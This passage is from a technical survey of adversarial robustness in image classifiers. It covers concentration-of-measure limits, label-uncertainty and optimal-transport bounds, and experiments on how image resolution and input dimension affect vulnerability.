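| MNIST | 1% | 3.16 | 1.02% → 4.15% | 1.18% → 9.73% |
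| MNIST | 1% | 4.74 | 1.07% → 10.09% | 1.18% → 23.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 1.58 | 5.07% → 7.77% | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 3.16 | 4.99% → 16.23% | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 4.74 | 5.21% → 20.10% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.25 | 5.16% → 5.53% | 5.27% → 5.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.49 | 5.14% → 5.83% | 5.27% → 5.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.98 | 5.12% → 6.56% | 5.27% → 6.47% |
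| SVHN | 5% | 0.31 | 6.92% → 7.34% | not tested |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.63 | 7.30% → 8.16% | not tested |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.94 | 7.56% → 8.94% | not tested |

Real images are far less concentrated in L2 than uniform data, so the theorems give much weaker bounds on them. For uniform data on the cube, any set with the same starting probability as the CIFAR-10 balls must grow to at least 34% at an L2 budget of 0.49, but the balls grow to only 5.8% on the real images. For MNIST at 1.58, the figures are 95% and 2.2%. In L∞ the difference is small on CIFAR-10, because even uniform data force almost no growth at 8/255. Uniform data force growth from 5.2% to 6.1%, and the measured set grows to 6.3%.

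### Errors that a trained classifier would make

A slow-growing set may be a strange place for a classifier to make its errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give an example in which two classes form equal normal clusters and the true boundary runs halfway between them. They prove that the slowest-growing set under L2 is a half-space at the far end of one cluster. Any sensible classifier gets those points right, because all their neighbours have the same label, and makes its mistakes near the boundary instead. Standard concentration does not use labels, so it still allows for a classifier that errs only at the far end.

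Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to sets of ambiguous images. For one image, they define label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who choose the dataset's label) + (largest share who choose any one other label).

If 70% of people call an image a cat, 20% call it a dog, and the dataset's label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that everyone agrees with the dataset, 1 means that the dataset's label ties with the most common other label, and 2 means that everyone chooses the same other label. The answers come from CIFAR-10H, which has human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of these images have an uncertainty below 0.1.

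Classifiers err more often on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans tested robust models from RobustBench and found that the images they misclassified had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. In their own training runs, the average for misclassified images rose as classifiers became more accurate, presumably because the easy mistakes disappeared first. Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for slow-growing sets, requiring each set to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

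At 8/255 with an error floor of 8%, the restriction lowers the estimated limit from about 90% to about 82%. This closes about a third of the gap between the limit and the robust accuracy of the best model at the time, which was 66%. At 4/255 with a 5% floor, the estimated limit falls only from 93.9% to 92.6%, and the second figure varies by about 1.1 points between random splits of the data.

The evidence does not support Zhang and Evans's claim that 82% is the most one can hope for from a classifier with at least 8% errors. The limit applies only to classifiers whose errors are as ambiguous as those of current models. The search also places balls or cubes greedily, and a better search could raise the limit by finding an equally ambiguous set that grows more slowly, as happened when half-spaces replaced boxes.

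Their experiment on abstaining also suggests that ambiguous images explain little of the remaining vulnerability. They let a robust classifier decline to answer on the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7, which raised its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Accuracy would have risen to 60.7% if the classifier had previously failed on all of those images. It therefore almost always fails on the most ambiguous images under attack, but they account for only about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points of failures. The rest occur on images that people find clearer.

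### Pairs of images that no classifier can separate

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use labels in another way that needs no error floor. They start with two images from different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. A classifier must give that shared image one label, so it fails on at least one of the originals. Under a norm budget of ε, the attacker can do this when the originals are at most 2ε apart.

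Suppose a sample has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 10 cats can each be paired with a different dog within 2ε. Any classifier then fails on at least 10 of the 200 images, or 5%. The largest number of such pairs gives the best bound. For general distributions, pairing becomes a problem of optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving probability between two points costs 0 if an attacker can make them coincide and 1 otherwise. For two equally common classes, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

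lowest possible error under attack = ½·(1 − transport cost).

In the example, 90% of the cats have no partner, so the cost is 0.9 and the minimum error is 5%. Some classifier attains this minimum, so the result is exact for a given pair of distributions.

They solve the case of two normal classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The best attack shifts each class towards the other, and a linear classifier is optimal. If the input values are independent, an L∞ attacker can move each class mean up to ε towards the other in every coordinate. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a mean that is 0.02 above the midpoint in one class and 0.02 below it in the other. Without an attack, the best classifier errs on about 5 inputs in a million. The lowest possible error rises to 17% at ε = 4/255 and to 50% at 8/255, where the attacker can erase the difference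 between the classes. Concentration alone could not show this, because the result depends on how close the classes are.

On image samples, the bound is zero until ε reaches half the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes. Based on the L∞ distances reported by Yang and colleagues, and excluding the few duplicate and noisy images, the bound becomes non-zero at an ε of about 0.37 on MNIST, 27/255 on CIFAR-10, 12/255 on SVHN and 23/255 on Restricted ImageNet. These are all above the values of ε usually used. Prescott and colleagues also note that the bound is close to zero for L∞ and informative only for L2.

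Bhagoji and colleagues also compared the bound with trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between them grows with the budget, most on CIFAR-10. The bound is exact for the sample, but the full distribution may contain close pairs that the sample missed, as with the distances of Yang and colleagues. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Bhagoji and colleagues do not establish how the bound for the sample relates to the bound for the full distribution.

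### The limits beside current classifiers

The table sets the estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 beside the most robust model in Bunzel's collection.

| Estimate | Error floor | Robustness it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5% | 81.9% |
| Boxes | 12.7% | 70.8% |
| Half-spaces | 5% | 93.7% |
| Ambiguous sets | 8% | about 82% |
| Closest pairs, training images | none | 100% |
| Best trained model, for comparison | 6.4% (its actual error) | 75.3% (measured) |

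The best model, which errs on 6.4% of images, is already more robust than the boxes allow at an error floor of 12.7%. This is possible because the model makes half as many errors and the boxes' figure was not a true ceiling. The gap between the best model and Zhang and Evans's 82% limit has shrunk from 16 points to about 7. That limit assumes at least 8% errors, so their method would give a somewhat higher one for this model. A model with at least 8% errors that exceeded 82% would show either that the search had missed a better set or that the model's errors were less ambiguous than those of earlier models.

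The half-space estimate is the most useful one for judging concentration. The set grows by about one percentage point at 8/255, while an attack at that budget lowers the best model's accuracy by 18 points. Concentration can therefore make only a small part of the observed failures unavoidable. That part is probably not zero, since any expansion of the set is likely to take in a few more images.

The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. It could come from limited data, from the training methods, or from classes that are closer together than the samples suggest. The slow-growing half-space shows that a robust error set exists, but not that training can produce a classifier with those errors. Zhang and Evans' result supports the view that some error sets are much easier to find than to learn.

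### Larger images and changed pixels

The concentration estimates all use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and none uses L0. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best published robust accuracy had reached about 62% by 2024, but there is no concentration estimate to compare it with.

The amount of computation the search needs is one obstacle. Prescott and colleagues' method finds the principal components of the covariance matrix of all input values, which takes work that grows as d³. At ImageNet's usual image size, the matrix has about 23 billion entries, and finding the components takes about 118,000 times as much work as on CIFAR-10. The label-uncertainty method also needs human answers for every image. Zhang and Evans tried to replace these with a classifier's estimates of which labels are wrong, but the estimates did not match human judgement well.

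A useful L∞ estimate for large images does not need the full search, because any half-space gives a valid one. The simplest half-space thresholds one colour value of one pixel. If that value were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a half-space containing 25% of the images would grow to contain 26.6% under a perturbation of 4/255, whatever the resolution. Real pixel values are not evenly spread, so someone would have to count them, but concentration probably explains little of why ImageNet models fail under L∞ perturbations.

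A set defined by a single pixel's value is useless for L0, because changing that pixel is always enough to cross the boundary. Average brightness works better. Changing 60 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves the average by at most 0.02. If average brightness were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.18, as in the earlier example of correlated values, the set of the darkest 5% of images would grow to about 6.2%. At ImageNet's size, with 300 changed values, it would grow to about 5.1%. These figures depend on the assumed distribution, but checking them on real images would require only each image's average brightness.

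## Experiments that change image resolution

Changing only the resolution of the same images is a cleaner test of the effect of input dimension d than comparing MNIST with ImageNet, which also differ in their images and number of classes. Shafahi and colleagues did this by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. With b = 2 the images are 56 by 56 (d = 3,136), and with b = 4 they are 112 by 112 (d = 12,544).

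### Enlarged digits

Enlarging the digits multiplies the unavoidable L2 perturbation by exactly b. Every classifier of the original digits fails on at least a share p of a class under L2 perturbations of size ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits fails on at least a share p of that class under L2 perturbations of size bε.

One half of the proof adds an enlarging step in front of any classifier of enlarged digits, which gives a classifier of original digits. By assumption, this combined classifier fails on a share p of digits under perturbations of size up to ε. Enlarging a perturbation repeats each of its values b² times, which multiplies its L2 length by b. So wherever the combined classifier fails within ε, the large-image classifier fails within bε.

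The other half of the argument takes any classifier of the original digits and first averages each block of the enlarged image back to one pixel. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to a length of at most ε. If every classifier of enlarged images fails on a share p of images under perturbations of length at most bε, so does this combined classifier. Each of its failures is also a failure of the original classifier under a perturbation of length at most ε.

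An enlarged image also has b times the L2 norm of the original, so neither the limit relative to the image nor the mean squared error changes. But for uniform data in the cube, the limit shrinks relative to the image. Shafahi and colleagues explain the difference by a density ceiling U_c that grows just fast enough to cancel the exponential term. This explanation is only informal, because enlarged digits vary in at most 784 directions and so have no finite density in the larger cube. The proof does not require the data to have a finite density.

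The same argument multiplies the L1 limit by b² and leaves the L∞ limit unchanged. The averaging step fails under L0 because changing one pixel in a block changes the block's average. Taking the median of each block works instead, since an attacker must change at least half of a block's pixels to move its median. The L0 limit therefore grows by a factor between b²/2 and b².

These limits hold for all classifiers, but an ordinary network does much worse. Shafahi and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool with L2 perturbations than the network for the original digits. With adversarial training, the curve of failures against L2 perturbation size became twice as wide each time the image's side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit itself. The curves also rose steeply at a critical perturbation size. Because of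 these two features, Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks operate near the limit.

The evidence for that is weak, because a network that averages each block and then applies a fixed small classifier has the same scaling, even if the small classifier is poor. A steep curve only means that most images lie at similar distances from the decision boundary. Gilmer and colleagues also found a half-space on MNIST that leaves room for greater robustness than trained networks have reached.

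Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56 MNIST with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same d (3,136 against 3,072) and the same number of classes (ten). The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so d alone does not determine how robust a trained network is. They attribute part of the gap to a lower density ceiling for CIFAR-10, which would make its fundamental limit worse, but they did not measure U_c. Distance between classes is an equally plausible cause, since Yang and colleagues measured much smaller L∞ distances between classes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

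### Gradients that grow with dimension

If larger images are not inherently harder to defend, something in ordinary training must make networks worse on them. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace this to how networks are initialized. Training lowers the loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. A small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each input value.

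Standard initialization gives the weights of a neuron connected to all d input values a variance of 1/d, which keeps the size of its output the same for any number of inputs. A typical weight is therefore about 1/√d, and an L∞ attacker who can change each value by up to ε can shift the output by about ε·d/√d = ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted in 2015 that the shift would grow in proportion to d, because they treated the weight size as fixed.

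Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rate holds at initialization for a broad class of networks of any depth and width, including fully connected and convolutional ones. The proof assumes ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and independent random weights. It does not cover residual networks such as ResNet50.

The L2 norm of the gradient of the network's outputs does not depend on d. If the gaps between the outputs for different classes also stay the same, the decision boundary stays at a constant L2 distance from the input. This matches the rate for spread-out data in the cube, but it comes from the weights and would appear for any data. On enlarged images, a network that first averaged each block would have a gradient b times shorter and a boundary b times farther away, but standard initialization does not build in this averaging. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found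 that average-pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, reduce the gradients.

The theorem in "First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" describes untrained networks, so the paper also tests trained ones. It enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trains networks with nearly the same structure and the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew as √d, an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest, and the networks became more vulnerable to L∞ attacks as image size increased. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size.

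Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it. The networks then reached nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, which is possible because the L∞ limit does not change when images are enlarged. Accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth disappeared. However, the attacks were only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, which is one-fortieth of the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

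Copying pixels adds no information, so the group repeated the experiment with images that contained more detail at higher resolutions. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones, took about 80,000 images at 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on d in essentially the same way as before. But adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped once training controlled the gradients.

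The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and this discrepancy also grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks revert towards their initial behaviour away from the training images. Stopping training early reduced vulnerability, while training for the last few points of accuracy made the gradients much larger.

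### Attacks confined to some of the dimensions

Changing the resolution means training a new network each time. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the network and the images fixed and varied how many dimensions the attacker could use. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they drew a random k-dimensional subspace, defined by either k randomly chosen input values or k random orthogonal directions, and allowed perturbations only within it.

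The success rate turned out to depend almost entirely on the single quantity

ε·(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an Lp budget ε.

For L∞, q is 1, so an attacker who controls 10% of the values needs ten times the budget to succeed as often as one who controls all of them. For L2, q is 2 and the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget. On ImageNet, 10% is about 15,000 values. An attacker limited to these would need an L∞ budget of 40/255 to match 4/255 on the whole image, or an L2 budget of 9.5 to match 3.

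The formula follows from the distance to a flat boundary. An attacker who can change only k values can use only the weights on those values, so the distance is the margin divided by the Lq norm of those weights. On average, k randomly chosen values account for a fraction k/d of the sum of the q-th powers of all the weights. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q). For L1 perturbations, only the largest weight matters, so the formula predicts that k has no effect. But a random subset often misses the largest weight, and Godfrey and colleagues found that the formula partly breaks down for L1.

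The same linear model gives both this L∞ rate, proportional to k, and the √d rate of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. In a subspace experiment, the weights stay fixed when the attacker loses access to some values, whereas a new network for larger images starts with smaller weights. A subspace experiment is therefore a poor substitute for a change of resolution, although Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the two are effectively equivalent.

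They also applied the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to k dimensions, where it would make success under L2 and L∞ independent of k. Their curves do not match this prediction, but they do not call the mismatch a contradiction, because the theorem comes from a chain of inequalities. The curves do not contradict the theorem, because it requires the region outside the class to fill at least half of the space that the attacker can search. If the boundary is a threshold on the average of all values and the attacker can change 10% of them, the other 90% typically move the average away from the boundary by three times the standard deviation of the attacker's contribution. Nearly all of the points the attacker can reach then lie on the same side of the boundary.

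Godfrey and colleagues see their results as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in networks with many inputs. The results fit that view, but they cover only three ordinarily trained image classifiers and only random subspaces. An attacker who chooses the subspace well could do better.

### Photographs at four sizes

The largest resolution experiment is by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who attacked networks on VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, the three datasets for which they had measured localization. They shrank the original images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000, a 39-fold increase.

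At each size they trained a MobileNet, an EfficientNet, a ResNet50, and a classifier on top of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on captioned images. Each came in four versions, for 192 networks in all: undefended, adversarially trained, and two that clean the input first, by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each correctly classified image, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90% of these images.

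As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, that error for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as d grows.

The conclusion depends on whether distance is measured as mean squared error or in L2, because the mean squared error falls whenever the L2 distance grows more slowly than √d. The table converts their results to L2. The growth factor would be 1 if the L2 distance stayed constant, as for spread-out data in the cube, and 6.25 at the limit for enlarged images.

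| Dataset | Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | ResNet50, adversarially trained | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 2.6 |
| Food-30 | ResNet50, undefended | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.2 |
| Food-30 | CLIP, undefended | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| VegSeed | ResNet50, adversarially trained | 1.72 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 2.6 |
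| ResynthDB | ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| ResynthDB | ResNet50, undefended | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB | most robust network at each size | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.3 |

On the seed and food photographs, the L2 distance for these networks grows, but more slowly than for enlarged images. On ResynthDB, the ResNet50 distances shrink even in raw L2, which neither scaling predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where classification relies on weak cues. The ResynthDB classes differ only in the traces of an image generator, which may well be faint. At 400 pixels, the undefended ResNet50 fails after a perturbation of L2 size 0.16, the same L2 size as changing about 1,600 of the 480,000 values by one brightness level each.

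### Why the best classifier does not get worse

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. The averaging half of the proof for enlarged digits partly answers this question, because it also applies to photographs with real detail.

Suppose each 64×64 image is the block average of a 256×256 one. Any classifier for the small images can then classify the large ones by averaging them first. Its accuracy on unaltered images stays the same, and fooling it takes an L2 perturbation at least four times as large, so the mean squared error needed is at least as large as for the small images. The best achievable robustness at a given mean squared error therefore cannot fall as resolution rises. If the measured mean squared error needed to fool networks does fall, the higher-resolution networks are less robust than they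 could be.

For the adversarially trained ResNet50 on Food-30, the 64-pixel network with averaging in front would need a perturbation of about 7.9 on 256-pixel images and 12.3 on 400-pixel images, whereas the networks trained at those sizes failed at 4.1 and 5.2. These figures are approximate because the group shrank images by bilinear interpolation, which is not a block average, and the attack may have missed shorter perturbations on the small images. The averaging network would also have the lower accuracy that the group usually saw at small sizes. The loss of accuracy might be large on ResynthDB if the generators' traces survive only in fine detail.

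The argument does not show what goes wrong in training, and several features of the experiment make the cause hard to determine. The three convolutional networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, usually at about 224 pixels. The smallest images are much further from those pretraining conditions than the 256-pixel images are, which may explain part of the difference between sizes.

Adversarial training used 200 attack steps with a step size of 0.01 at every image size. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is common for this attack, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. A perturbation of that length has a mean squared error 39 times smaller at 400 pixels per side than at 64. The larger networks would then have trained against much weaker attacks per pixel, which could explain some of their lower robustness in mean squared error. The final tests allowed up to 5,000 steps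 and tuned the step size.

CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its own input dimension stayed fixed. The mean squared error needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. With 64-pixel images, the attacker can change CLIP's input only by a smooth, enlarged version of a 64-pixel perturbation, much like an attacker confined to a subspace. The trend for CLIP therefore reflects the resizing step and the images, not an increase in the network's input dimension.

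The same group extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. They showed that reaching a particular class requires little more perturbation than leaving the original one. If every class region has volume at least V₀, the extra L2 distance is at most √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in every dimension, which is 0.86 for V₀ = 0.1 and 1.5 for V₀ = 0.001. The theorem's bound still depends on the density ceiling U_c, so it gives no guarantee for the localized classes in their datasets.

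In these experiments, a targeted attack on the most robust Food-30 network needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. This ratio also fell on VegSeed but rose slightly on ResynthDB. The gap in L2 distance between the two attacks on Food-30 grew from 1.7 to 3.2, while the extra distance in the theorem stays constant, so the results agree with the theory only qualitatively.

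### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a different explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, and argue that this set has far more dimensions than the set of natural images of the class. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network would accept exponentially many images that people would not, and every image would lie close to every class's manifold. They call this exponential misalignment.

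Each sample from the set starts as uniform noise and is adjusted repeatedly to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. The participation ratio of the samples is then computed as (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², where the λ_i are their variances along their principal components. It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and d if they vary equally along all of them.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. For an ImageNet ResNet50, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP gave similar values, and a prompt of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks had lower ratios, down to about 250. Samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks sometimes looked like a dog, a horse or a deer, while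 nearly all other samples looked like noise.

These measurements cover only trained networks, and the sampling method accounts for part of the correlation. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network accepts an image after a tiny change to the starting noise, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio must be near the maximum. A high ratio therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool from a noise image, so it is not independent evidence for the cause. The comparison with people is also uneven because it compares everything a network accepts with a collection of photographs, although people also recognise a cat in a photograph with slight noise on every pixel.

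Dimension alone does not bring a set close to other points, either. Salvatore and colleagues derive a formula for a toy model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid with k dimensions and typical radius R at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(d − k)/6 + (√(k/6) − R)², where the second term is zero if R exceeds √(k/6).

With d = 3,072 and a set of few dimensions, this is close to 512, the typical squared distance between two random points. In the simulation, it drops to about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30. But with a radius of only 1, the formula still gives 468 in full dimension, so the set has to be large as well as high-dimensional for the value to drop this much.

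Noise images connect this work to the concentration bounds because U_c is exactly 1 only for uniform noise. By the cube theorem, 99% of noise images lie within an L2 distance of 1.44 of any region that fills a tenth of the cube. Yet the mean squared distance from noise to the sets with the lowest dimension was about 600, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 24. If most noise images were that far away, those sets would fill less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the cube. But the search yields only an upper limit on each distance, so the true volume may be larger.

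The region can be this small because a network can label noise with low confidence, much like the "don't know" answer that Shafahi and colleagues allow as a way around their theorem. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly. For these networks, the set sampled with the 0.9 threshold probably leaves out most real photographs of the class, so its small size and its distance from noise do not measure how far those photographs are from being misclassified.
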